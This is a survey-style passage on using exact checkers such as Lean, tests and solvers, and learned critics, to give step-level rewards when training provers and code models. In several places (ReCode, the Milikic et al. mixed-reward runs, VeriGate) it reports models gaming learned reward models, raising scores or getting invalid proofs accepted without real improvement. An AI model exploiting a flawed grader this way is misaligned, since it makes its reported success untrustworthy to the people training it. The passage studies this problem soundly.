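Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples. The model generated four proofs for each example, and Lean had 15 seconds to check each proof. The table shows the share of theorems that each version proved within 64 attempts, with the standard deviation.

| Training | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (original STP-Lean) | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 19.1% ± 0.4 |
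| Outcome reward only | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% ± 0.6 | 17.9% ± 0.8 |
| **Both** | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Both, without first-error propagation | 58.2% ± 0.7 | 18.3% ± 0.3 |
| Both, without subtracting the success rate | 57.4% ± 0.7 | 18.3% ± 0.5 |
| Both, with $d_1 = d_2 = -0.1$ | 58.7% ± 0.8 | 18.1% ± 0.6 |
| Both, with the step term on every token of a tactic | 57.8% ± 0.7 | 18.1% ± 0.8 |
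| Both, with the step term on the last token | 57.5% ± 0.6 | 17.7% ± 0.5 |

The full method gained 2.5 points on miniF2F, or about six theorems. Outcome rewards alone gained 1.2 points, so the tactic scores account for about three of those theorems. On ProofNet, the full method raised the score from 17.2% to 18.6% with 32 attempts, while outcome rewards alone raised it to 17.4%. With 64 attempts, no version beat the original model.

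A second model, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, improved less on miniF2F. Its score at 64 attempts rose from 57.2% to 57.8%, compared with 57.4% using outcome rewards alone. On ProofNet, its score rose from 17.7% to 18.5%, compared with 17.6% using outcome rewards alone.

Several of these differences are about as large as the spread. The spread probably understates the uncertainty, because it seems to come from sampling one trained model repeatedly rather than from repeating the training. Kim and Yun also compared the designs on the test benchmarks themselves, so the best one may look slightly better than it is.

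The most revealing ablation sets $d_1$ equal to $d_2$. Every tactic in a failed proof then gets the same score, so training ignores where Lean found the error and uses only an outcome reward with extra weight on the first token of each tactic. This version scored 58.7% on miniF2F at 64 attempts, within noise of the full method, and did slightly better at 32 attempts (57.7% against 57.1%). On ProofNet it was about a point worse, or roughly two theorems. So on miniF2F, much of the gain may come from the extra weight on the choice of tactic rather than from using Lean's information about which tactic failed.

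Where that extra weight goes does seem to matter. Spreading the step term over every token or moving it to the last token removed the advantage over outcome rewards on miniF2F. Kim and Yun also tried crediting each tactic with the rewards of the tactics after it, as reinforcement learning often does. That version reached 57.5%, and they found its training unstable. They also object that a bad step could then earn credit from later steps, which makes little sense in a proof.

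These experiments don't show whether Lean could replace a learned PRM in training, because none of them includes one. Kim and Yun explain that they knew of no large collection of Lean proofs with step labels to train one on. But the tactic scores require almost no extra computation, because Lean already produces the error log when it checks a proof.

### Rewarding progress instead of validity

Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, use Lean to reward individual steps while training ReProver, a model that writes one tactic at a time. ReProver had been wasting much of its search on tactics that Lean rejected. For each proof state in a set of human-written proofs, the model proposes several tactics and Lean tries them all. An invalid tactic gets a negative reward and an applicable one gets a positive reward,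 with a further term for the number of goals that remain. The method looks only one step ahead, so it can compute these rewards without finishing a proof. Rajaee and colleagues report that it made the prover more accurate and efficient.

The number of open goals in a proof can be counted exactly, but it is only a rough guide to progress. In the "q and p" proof, the essential first step splits one goal into two, so the count rises even though the proof has advanced.

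Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, tested a similar measure along with two others. Their model writes a proof, reads Lean's message and revises, and the standard reward depends only on whether the proof passes. They tried adding three finer rewards, one at a time:

- The first depends on the number of tactics in the proof.
- The second measures automation, with more points for powerful tactics such as `ring` and `linarith`.
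- The third measures how far each tactic reduces the number of goals, using the formula $\max(0,\ 1 - g_\text{after}/g_\text{before})$.

In the "q and p" proof, this last formula gives `constructor` 0, the next tactic 0.5 and the final one 1, although the proof needs all three.

| Training | miniF2F, 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| None (Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B) | 63.1% |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
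| With the tactic-count reward | 69.2% |
| With the automation reward | 68.0% |
| With the goal-reduction reward | 67.2% |

Two of the three finer rewards did slightly worse than rewarding only success or failure. The differences are only one to three theorems, and Ji and colleagues report no spread, so the safest reading is that none of the additions made much difference. It is also unclear whether the best of the three favoured shorter or longer proofs. Ji and colleagues write that shorter proofs are often better, but their formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer ones.

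This result doesn't contradict Kim and Yun's, because the two methods reward different things. Ji and colleagues add the finer rewards only to successful proofs and apply the total to the whole proof. The rewards can therefore favour one correct proof over another, but can't identify the valid steps in a failed one. Ji and colleagues still consider fine-grained rewards worth exploring.

### Labelling lines of code

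Tests check a program as a whole, so they don't check each line the way Lean checks each tactic. In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) label individual lines by editing programs that are known to work. Their system, PRL-Coder, starts from a correct solution and labels all its lines positive. A second language model then edits the program one line at a time, either mutating the line to change its behavior or refactoring it to preserve its behavior. The edited line gets a positive label if the program still compiles and passes every test, and a negative one otherwise.

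The corrected median function from earlier shows how this works, with its two tests for `[3, 1, 2]` and `[1, 2, 3, 4]`.

| Edited line | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `if n % 2 != 0:` | Passes both tests | Positive |
| `if n % 2 == 0:` | Returns 1.5 instead of 2 for `[3, 1, 2]` | Negative |
| `xs = sorted(set(xs))` | Passes both tests | Positive, but wrong |

The last edit removes repeated numbers, so the function would return 3 instead of 1 for `[1, 1, 1, 5]`. Neither test catches this because neither contains a repeated number. Ye and colleagues found that MBPP's tests also missed many faulty edits, so they had a language model write extra tests.

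The labels then train a PRM, which scores each line during reinforcement learning. So PRL-Coder uses exact checks to make the PRM's training data, but the rewards themselves are predictions. The PRM was right on 76% of held-out examples, recognising 84% of positive lines but only 65% of negative ones.

Ye and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters and tested it on 100 MBPP problems with the extra tests.

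| Training | pass@1 | pass@80 | pass@80, longest programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.0% | 60.3% | 50.0% |
| Best result with outcome rewards | 20.1% | 62.0% | 53.4% |
| PRL-Coder | 18.7% | 63.8% | 59.6% |

The best outcome-supervision result in each column comes from a different method. The paper says that process supervision "significantly surpasses" outcome supervision, but this fits only the pass@80 results, since an outcome reward model did better with one attempt. The gain on long programs would make sense if step labels help most when there are many steps to tell apart, but long programs are only part of a small test set. The process and outcome models also had different training data.

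*Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024) labels the model's own programs instead of edited ones. It has a model complete the first few lines of a program several times and uses the test results to judge whether those lines can still lead to a correct program. A binary search finds the point where they no longer can, in about five rounds for a 32-line program. This is close to Math-Shepherd's method, with tests in place of the answer key.

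A learned score can also go wrong once a model trains against it. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to grade the reasoning that comes before a program. When they added this grade to the test reward, the grade rose to nearly 1.0, its maximum, within 50 training steps, while the programs stopped improving. Counting the grade only for programs that passed every test prevented this. But good reasoning in a failed attempt then earns no reward, even though step rewards are partly meant to reward it.

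### Putting the penalty where the program goes wrong

*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) keeps the outcome reward but changes which tokens receive it. If a program crashes or doesn't compile, the penalty goes to the place named in the error message. If it runs but fails a test, the method runs it and a correct reference solution on the same input and compares the values of their variables during execution. A language model finds the first point where the two runs differ, and the tokens there share the whole penalty.

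In one example, a function has to find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. For `[1, 3, 3, 5]` it returns 4 instead of 3, because it compares numbers with `>=` rather than `>`. Its run first differs from that of a correct version when it compares the two 3s, so the penalty falls on that comparison instead of being spread over the whole function, as it would be in plain GRPO.

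Kumar and colleagues also tried placing the penalty elsewhere, using a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

| Where the penalty goes | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the program | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| A random point that the program reached | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| The last difference between the runs | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| The first difference between the runs | 82.1% | 68.9% |

This is better evidence for step-level credit than the Lean experiments provide, because it compares the right location with a random one. Concentrating the penalty achieved almost nothing unless it was applied at the right location. The gain on HumanEval is only about five problems, though, and Kumar and colleagues report no measure of spread. Their method also depends on a reference solution and on a language model to compare the runs, so the location doesn't come from an exact check, as it does in Lean. The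 method sets aside programs whose structure differs too much from the reference, including some that may be correct.

Sometimes a failure can't be traced to any existing code, because the fault is missing code. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models to write interactive web pages, therefore traces only the actions that work and shifts credit towards the functions that ran during them.

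### When every attempt fails

The methods of Kim and Yun, Ye and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues raised overall scores by at most about three points compared with outcome rewards alone, and sometimes not at all. Fan and colleagues achieved a slightly larger gain, from 54.9% to 58.5% on average over several code benchmarks, but their extra reward is a learned grade for the whole reasoning, not an exact check on each step. The models in these studies all have about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones could behave differently. But Seed-Prover 1.5 became one of the strongest provers with rewards only for complete proofs, so step rewards are evidently not necessary.

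Step rewards could help most on hard theorems. If a model proves a theorem 5% of the time, all four attempts in a group fail about 81% of the time. Every reward then equals the group mean, so the outcome advantage is zero and outcome rewards alone give GRPO no training signal. Kim and Yun's step terms would still be −0.05 for valid tactics and −0.10 for broken ones, so training would discourage both, but broken tactics more.

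There are simpler ways to deal with groups in which every attempt fails. Ji and colleagues sample 24 attempts per theorem, which would lower the chance of such a group to about 29%. They also train only on theorems that the model proves in one eighth to one half of its attempts, which leaves out the hardest ones. Kim and Yun don't report separately on groups where every proof failed, so it is unclear whether their gain came from the theorems where step rewards should matter most.

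## What does a learned critic add when an exact checker is available?

Lean can confirm that a proof step is valid, but a valid step can still be useless. Suppose the goal is "p or q" and the only known fact is q. The tactic `right` leaves the goal q, which the next tactic closes, while `left` leaves the goal p. Lean accepts both because a proof of either half would prove the whole statement. But p doesn't follow from q, so a prover that chose `left` has to backtrack. Lean's check guarantees only that proving the new goals would prove the old one, not that the new goals can be proved.

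Lean can't expose this dead end through a disproof either, because "not p" doesn't follow from q.

The missing quantity is the chance of finishing the proof from the current proof state $s$:

$$V_\pi(s) = \Pr(\text{prover } \pi \text{ completes a proof from } s \text{ within its budget}).$$

After `left`, this quantity is zero for every prover. For a provable but hard goal, it can be near zero for a weak prover and high for a strong one. A critic is a model that estimates this quantity or something close to it.

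The process reward models (PRMs) of Lightman and colleagues and of Gadetsky and colleagues judge whether steps are correct, while Math-Shepherd's labels estimate how likely a step is to lead to a correct final answer. Lean already checks whether steps are correct, so a PRM that scores correctness adds little there, but one that estimates the chance of completing the proof still provides new information.

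### Choosing which partial proof to extend

A prover that works one tactic at a time keeps a list of unfinished proof states and has to choose which one to extend. As George, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LeanProgress*, explain, the usual method is best-first search, which picks the state with the highest total log probability,

$$\sum_{j} \log p(a_j \mid s_j),$$

where $p(a_j \mid s_j)$ is the probability that the model gave to tactic $a_j$ in state $s_j$. Every tactic adds a negative number, so long proofs sink down the list. Eight tactics at probability 0.7 total −2.85, while a single tactic at 0.1 scores −2.30. The search would therefore extend the one implausible step before the eight plausible ones.

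Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, trained a critic to counter this. It learns from pairs of proof states rather than from probabilities. In one kind of pair, both states lie on the same successful proof, and the critic learns to score the later one higher. In the other, a state on the successful proof is paired with a sibling, a state that a different tactic produced from the same parent and that didn't lead to a proof. In the opening example, a proof through `right` would teach the critic to score q above p. (The labels are noisy, since some siblings are provable and the search just never finished them.)

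The table shows the share of miniF2F test theorems proved with and without the critic. Each pass is a separate search of up to 600 expansions.

| Passes | Tactic probabilities only | Critic guides half of the passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| 64 | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 59.4% | 65.9% |

Ordinary search had almost stopped improving by 64 passes, but search guided by the critic found proofs that more ordinary search did not. At 256 passes, combining the two proved about 16 more theorems than ordinary search alone. Some of that gain may come from mixing two search orders rather than from the quality of the critic's scores, because no run in this comparison gave all the passes to the critic. Comparing by number of passes also leaves out the compute needed to run the critic.

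On the training problems, proofs found with the critic had an average length of 4.44, compared with 1.66 for ordinary search. Training used about 21,000 days of processor time, 98.5% of it on problems the system never solved, so a good estimate of which problems it can solve could save much of that time. Wu and colleagues later had the critic score the unproved problems and continued only with the more promising half.

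LeanProgress predicts a quantity that is easier to interpret, the number of tactics still needed. George and colleagues ran best-first search on many theorems, kept the shortest proof of each, and labelled every state in it with the number of remaining steps. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on these labels. The model predicted the exact number 62.5% of the time when it saw only the current state, and 75.8% when it also saw the earlier tactics. In the latter case, its average error was 3.15 steps over all predictions, or about 13 steps over the incorrect ones.

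To guide the search, they combined the prediction with the usual score:

$$C(s) = \alpha N(s) + (1-\alpha)P(s), \qquad N(s) = -\frac{2\hat n(s)}{N_{\max}}.$$

Here $P$ is the log-probability score, $\hat n$ is the predicted number of remaining steps, $N_{\max}$ is the largest number of steps for any state in the proof, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the prediction.

| Weight of the prediction ($\alpha$) | Mathlib test theorems proved |
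|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 | 18.5% |

The gain of 3.8 points is larger than the 2.0 points gained from a fourfold increase in sampling (from 45.2% to 47.2%). But the prediction alone did far worse than no prediction. One likely reason is that every training example came from a successful proof, so the training data contained no dead ends. The model could easily rate the state after `left` as one step from completion, because p is a short and simple goal. The sibling pairs of Wu and colleagues give their critic examples of failure.

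Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also counts steps, but it learns from its own searches. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a network with 3 billion parameters that takes a proof state and produces both a list of tactics to try and an estimate of the state's value. The reward is −1 per tactic. When a proof splits into several goals, its value is that of the worst one:

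$$V(s) = -(\text{number of tactics in the longest remaining branch}).$$

In the proof of "q and p" from earlier, the value is −2 at the start and −1 after `constructor`, since each of the two new goals needs one more tactic. This measure counts `constructor` as progress, whereas the goal-counting reward of Ji and colleagues gave it no reward. Adding the branch lengths would also have worked, but using the longest branch encourages the system to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

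Lean supplies the data for this critic, so nobody has to label steps. AlphaProof attempted to prove or disprove statements from a set of about 80 million, and training on the attempts that Lean verified improved both the tactics its network proposes and the network's value estimates. By the end of training, it solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations, which earlier versions couldn't match even with far more. Because the tactics also improved, this gain can't be attributed to the value estimates alone.

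### VERITAS's Critic: deciding when to stop

A critic can also judge whether a theorem deserves a long search. In VERITAS, Acharya and colleagues use an ordinary language model as the Critic, prompting it for a probability with no extra training. The Critic scores proof states during the search. Before the search, it also reads the theorem and the first failed attempts and estimates the chance of success. If the estimate is below 0.1, the theorem gets two expansions instead of ten.

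| Critic's estimate | Solved, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Solved, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 2 of 23 | 1 of 29 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5 of 11 | 7 of 14 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 9 of 11 | 14 of 17 |
| 0.6 or more | 11 of 13 | 14 of 18 |

The Critic separates the hopeless theorems from the others well, but its estimated probabilities of success are too low. For example, the search solved nearly half of the theorems that the Critic scored between 0.1 and 0.3.

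The bottom group looks worse partly because it received less search. Acharya and colleagues checked this against their versions of COPRA and Reflexion, which spent their full budgets on the same theorems and solved at most two of them with either model. Some of these theorems can't be proved, since several miniF2F statements are false as written in Lean. The Critic marked 9 theorems as false with Haiku and 12 with Luna, but the search proved one of the theorems it had marked, so the Critic's label doesn't establish that a theorem is false.

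The Critic lowered the cost of the search by 29% with Haiku and 21% with Luna. Without it, the search solved one more theorem with Haiku and five more with Luna. The difference of one is within the variation between repeated runs, but the difference of five probably isn't, because three runs of the full system with Luna solved 202, 203 and 204 theorems, while the version without the Critic solved 207.

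Whether this is a good trade depends on how much a proof is worth. With Luna, the Critic saved $0.36 over the whole benchmark but lost five theorems, so proving each of them would have cost about seven cents. That is more than the two to three cents for each of VERITAS's other search proofs, but about the same as the cost per proof with the COPRA and Reflexion versions. Someone who wanted as many proofs as possible would switch the Critic off.

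### Predicting Lean's verdict

Checking a proof takes little time compared with finding one, but training a prover requires many checks. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which each training step produced 1,024 proofs. Lean took about 420 seconds to check them on 64 parallel workers, which was 40% of the step's total time, and the GPUs were idle during the checks.

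Two trained models predict the result of checking a proof in Lean. A classifier with 8 billion parameters reads the proof and outputs "true" or "false". A feedback model with 4 billion parameters copies the proof and inserts the proof states and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The classifier screens every proof, the feedback model examines those that pass, and the system accepts a proof only if both models accept it.

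This combination agreed with Lean on 87.8% of 68,932 proofs by three public provers. Rejecting every proof would have agreed with Lean on 59.2%. The combination checked 3.5 proofs per second on one H100 GPU, 4.2 times the rate of the 64 Lean workers.

With an accuracy of 87.8%, the combined system still accepted many invalid proofs. It kept 97.4% of valid proofs, which implies that it accepted about 19% of invalid ones, so roughly 22% of the proofs it accepted were invalid. If the error rates stayed the same on a set where only 9% of the proofs are valid, as in the ProofNet part of the test, about two thirds of the accepted proofs would be invalid.

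The predicted error messages are also a poor substitute for real ones. On a balanced sample, the feedback model predicted no error for 260 of 1,002 invalid proofs. In one of them, Lean reported that the lemma `orderOf_conj` didn't exist, but the model continued past it and predicted a complete proof. A revision loop that relied on these predictions would have had no error message to work from in these cases.

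The predictions work better for choosing which proofs Lean checks first. When Lean could check only one of the roughly 27 proofs available for each ProofNet problem, using the predictions to pick that proof yielded a valid one for 57.2% of the problems that had one, compared with 47.9% for a random pick. With eight checks per problem, the gap shrank to about two percentage points.

### Mixing predictions with real verdicts

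Milikic and colleagues then used the predictions in training. Lean and the two models process each batch in parallel. When the models finish, after about 90 seconds, the system keeps the verdicts Lean has returned, about 43% of the total, and uses predictions for the rest. This shortened each training step by about 31%.

The table shows an 8-billion-parameter prover's results on miniF2F after one pass through the training problems. Lean checked all the final proofs, whatever the source of the rewards.

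| Source of rewards | pass@1 | pass@32 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Lean, 60-second limit per proof | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Lean and predictions | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |
| Lean, 13-second limit per proof | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |
| Predictions only | 59.0% | 70.7% | Not reported |

The mixed rewards did better than the 13-second limit by more than two points on each measure. This is the fairest comparison because both methods take the same time. Lean's verdicts are exact only when it finishes checking, so a short limit does harm by counting timeouts against proofs that may be correct. Even with the 60-second limit, more than half of the timed-out proofs that a longer check could resolve were valid.

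The prover also learned to exploit the predictions. The combined system accepted 17.8% of invalid proofs at step 25 and 28.9% at step 250. With the classifier alone, the share rose from 37.0% to 74.1%. A much smaller predictor accepted nearly everything by the end, and the prover trained with it scored 48.4% at pass@1, lower than before training. Lean supplied about 30% to 45% of the verdicts in all these runs, so a minority of exact rewards doesn't protect training from a bad predictor.

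Training the classifier and the feedback model also took 728 GPU-hours. Mixed rewards saved about 130 GPU-hours per training run, so recovering that compute takes about six runs. Laboratories with many more processors for Lean would gain less.

### Judging unit tests without running them

Running code can be slow too, especially when judging whether a new unit test is any good. One way to measure this is mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to a program and counts how many of the changed versions, called mutants, fail the tests. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict, from the text of a program and its tests, whether the test suite will still compile and run with a new test added, whether that test will reach more lines of code, and whether it will catch more mutants.

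The best model, with 7 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. On separate projects with tests written by newer language models, most scores fell to between 0.54 and 0.61. A larger version made all its predictions in under three hours, while building the projects and running everything took several days.

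The model's predictions might help to decide which tests to run first, but they are too unreliable to decide which ones to keep, although Bruches and colleagues argue that they can replace full test runs without losing accuracy. For GPT-5, the model predicted that 33% of the tests were useful, close to the 36% found by running them, but only because its errors cancelled out. In Go, 67% of GPT-5's tests were useful and the model predicted 41%, while in Java 7% were useful and it predicted 27%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the errors didn't cancel out, and the model predicted 27% when the true figure was 8%. Bruches and colleagues haven't yet used the model as a reward in training.

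### Letting the outcome check decide when step scores count

*VeriGate* gives a learned critic a narrower role in training on ordinary mathematics, where a program compares the final answer with a key. It uses a process reward model (PRM) when every attempt in a GRPO group fails, which happened on 45.6% of MATH problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model before training. When some attempts succeed and others fail, it uses only the outcome reward.

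In that case each step gets credit for itself and for everything after it. If the PRM gives step $k$ of attempt $i$ the score $r_{i,k}$, and the attempt has $S_i$ steps, the credit for step $j$ is

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}.$$

VeriGate then subtracts the group's average credit and divides by the standard deviation, so a habit of phrasing that raised every credit in the group by the same amount would not change the normalized credits.

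The comparison below shows how much accuracy depends on the gate, the rule that uses the outcome check to determine when the PRM's scores count. The figures are the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracies over six benchmarks. Training on outcome rewards alone gave 24.8%.

| Use of the PRM's scores | On every problem | Only when all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied into one reward per attempt | 10.0% | 26.7% |
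| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Using the PRM on every problem made the model worse than using no PRM. With the gate, even crudely multiplying the scores beat outcome rewards, and assigning credit to steps more carefully added only about another point. *VeriGate* reports an average improvement of about 20%, but this averages relative gains, and most of it comes from one benchmark where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The average gain was 3.0 percentage points, and 1.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters.

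On a test of hard problems, the model trained on multiplied scores without the gate averaged 0.51 from the PRM it had trained against, but only 0.03 from a different PRM. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, so the ungated model's higher score from the training PRM did not reflect more correct answers.

### Cost, coverage or correctness

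Lean rejects an invalid proof even when a critic misjudges it, as with the learned judges in Seed-Prover 1.5. The critic therefore affects only how much computation a proof takes and which theorems the system proves within its budget. Wu and colleagues used the critic's estimates to prove more theorems, while VERITAS used them to reduce the computation spent on search and proved slightly fewer.

A learned critic can compromise correctness only when its predictions replace an exact check. With the mixed rewards used by Milikic and colleagues, wrong predictions could distort what the prover learned, but Lean still rejected any invalid proof in the final evaluation. A project that kept unit tests because a model predicted they were useful, without ever running them, would have no such safeguard.

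## Can exact checks reach reasoning written in ordinary language?

Most of the reasoning that PRMs score is ordinary prose, so a step has to be translated into Lean before Lean can check it. Another language model usually does the translation, and Lean can't check whether the translation matches the prose.

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and a model concludes that the original price was $36. The translation assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, and Lean proves that the original price is 36. But the translator, not Lean, turned "60% off" into 0.4. If the translator had written 0.6, Lean would have rejected the correct answer and accepted a wrong one, $24.

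Some systems accept this risk and translate every step. Others use exact checkers only to label training data for a process reward model (PRM), and others check only the parts of a task that are already formal.

### Translating each step into Lean

Safe has GPT-4o turn each step of a solution into a Lean theorem, with the earlier facts as premises and the new claim as the goal. A specialist prover then tries up to 16 times to prove it. In a test, GPT-4o produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 of 43,652 steps, or 70.6%. The paper gives 72.2%, which doesn't match its own counts. Some of the remaining steps, such as those that only repeat or summarise, needed no check, and others were hard to express in Lean.

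The prover proved 81.2% of the translated statements, which is 57% of all steps. GPT-4o-mini judged 80.9% of the translations faithful, so for nearly one in five, the prover may have checked a different claim from the one in the solution.

When the prover finds no proof, the step may be false, its formal translation may be wrong, or the prover may be too weak, so a single verdict is weak evidence. Steps with a proof came from solutions with the right final answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for steps without one. Safe feeds the sequence of verdicts to a small neural network, which learns which patterns go with right answers, and combines the network's score with one from a process reward model (PRM).

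The table shows how often each method picked a correct solution from five by Llama 3.1 on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% |
| Lean verdicts only | 55.1% |
| PRM only | 58.1% |
| PRM and an outcome reward model | 59.6% |
| PRM and Lean verdicts (Safe) | 60.0% |

The Lean verdicts improved on the PRM, but a second learned model improved on it almost as much. On solutions from another model, DeepSeek-Math, Safe beat the best pair of learned models by a wider margin, 52.4% to 50.1%. Safe needs roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a PRM.

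### Translators that correct mistakes

A translator must preserve the errors in a piece of reasoning if a checker is to find them. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FaithformBench* with steps from ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions in which human experts marked the first error. They took valid steps, made an invalid version of each, and had eight systems translate both versions into Lean. A prover then tried to prove or refute every translation. If an invalid step became a provable statement, the translator had silently corrected it.

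In one case, a 45 in a step was changed to 51. A translator called Kimina then declared $x$ a natural number, although it had correctly treated $x$ as a real number in the original version. One premise was $3^x = 5$, which no natural number satisfies. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so Lean would accept the false step.

All four specialist translators often corrected errors in this way, and the ones best at translating valid steps did so most often. Perhaps this is because the specialists had learned mainly from true theorems, for which a provable translation is usually a good one. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 did it much less often. The test can expose unfaithful translations but can't confirm that a translation is faithful, since a translator that turned every valid step into $0 = 0$ and every invalid one into $0 = 1$ would pass.

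### Asking the model for less than a proof

The model that does the reasoning can also write the formal version. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) first asked models with 7 billion parameters to follow their reasoning with a Lean proof of each step. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did often consisted of a single call to `simp`, an automatic simplification tactic, and had little to do with the written reasoning. Reinforcement learning therefore had few successful proofs to learn from, and calling a prover while the model was still writing would also have slowed training.

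Their own method, PRoSFI, asks the model only for a short record of each step. Suppose the premises are h1, "if it rains, the road is wet", h2, "if the road is wet, it is slippery", and h3, "it rains". The records for a two-step argument would contain:

| Identifier | Depends on | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | h1, h3 | Modus ponens | Wet |
| s2 | h2, s1 | Modus ponens | Slippery |

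The conclusions are in logical notation. A program turns each record into a small theorem, such as "h1 and h3 imply that the road is wet", and an automatic Lean tactic or a logic solver tries to prove it. If the model cited h2 and h3 for the first step, the check would fail even though the conclusion is true. Each step can depend on at most four others, so the model can't skip the intermediate steps by citing everything.

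The checker examines each step, but the whole solution gets a single reward. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but at least one step fails, and 0.1 if the answer is wrong but in the correct format.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 769 logic puzzles. They counted a solution as sound if its answer was right and another language model judged its reasoning valid.

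| Training | Hard puzzles: right | Hard puzzles: sound | Extra puzzles: right | Extra puzzles: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Lean proof of each step | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

When only answers were rewarded, most of the right answers rested on bad reasoning. PRoSFI removed much of this problem without lowering accuracy. The paper says that asking for Lean proofs did worse than rewarding answers alone, but its results show this only on the extra puzzles. PRoSFI also worked on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, raising the share of sound solutions from 47.9% to 80.9% on the hardest version, which has eight people.

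The soundness scores come from a learned judge because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the formal records may not cover everything in the prose. The puzzles also came with their premises in logical notation, which ordinary mathematics problems lack, so the model never had to translate the problem.

The system in *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the plain text of a problem, finds an answer, writes a Lean theorem stating that this answer is correct, and tries to prove it. Before the proof attempt, a language model judges whether the theorem matches the original question. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the system proved 19 theorems with this judge, and all 19 answers were right. Without the judge, it proved only 11, and 5 of the answers were wrong.

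Leang and colleagues used a language model to solve all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but found gaps between the model's written explanations and its Lean proofs. So they added another language model to compare the two.

### Labelling training data with exact checkers

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes FoVer, which uses exact checkers only to build training data for a process reward model (PRM). A language model solves formal problems step by step, and a checker labels each step as correct or incorrect. A PRM trained on these labels then scores reasoning written in ordinary language without a checker.

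For logic problems the checker is Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Suppose the premises are $A \to B$, $B \to C$ and $A$, and a model argues:

1. From $A \to B$ and $A$, conclude $B$.
2. From $B$ and $A \to B$, conclude $C$.

To check a step, Z3 tests whether the facts the step cites and the opposite of its conclusion can all be true at once. For the first step, these are $A \to B$, $A$ and "not $B$", which contradict each other, so the step is correct. For the second, $B$, $A \to B$ and "not $C$" can all be true, so the step is incorrect. Its conclusion does follow from the premises, but the model cited the wrong premise.

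Half of the data comes from logic problems and half from grade-school word problems. For the word problems, a model writes a formal proof that a proposed answer is right, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks the steps. The dataset has 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong. The method needs neither human labels nor the repeated rollouts that Math-Shepherd uses.

Kamoi and colleagues trained two PRMs on this data and tested them on ordinary prose. On ProcessBench, the chance that a PRM scores a random correct step above a random incorrect one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

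They also used the PRMs to choose the best of seven solutions. The table compares the accuracy of the chosen solutions with results from the same models before training.

| Task | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic in prose | 48.9% | 50.6% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 53.0% | 54.7% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
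| Knowledge questions without mathematics | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Timetables, tracking objects and sorting words | 74.0% | 80.0% | 69.7% | 70.7% |

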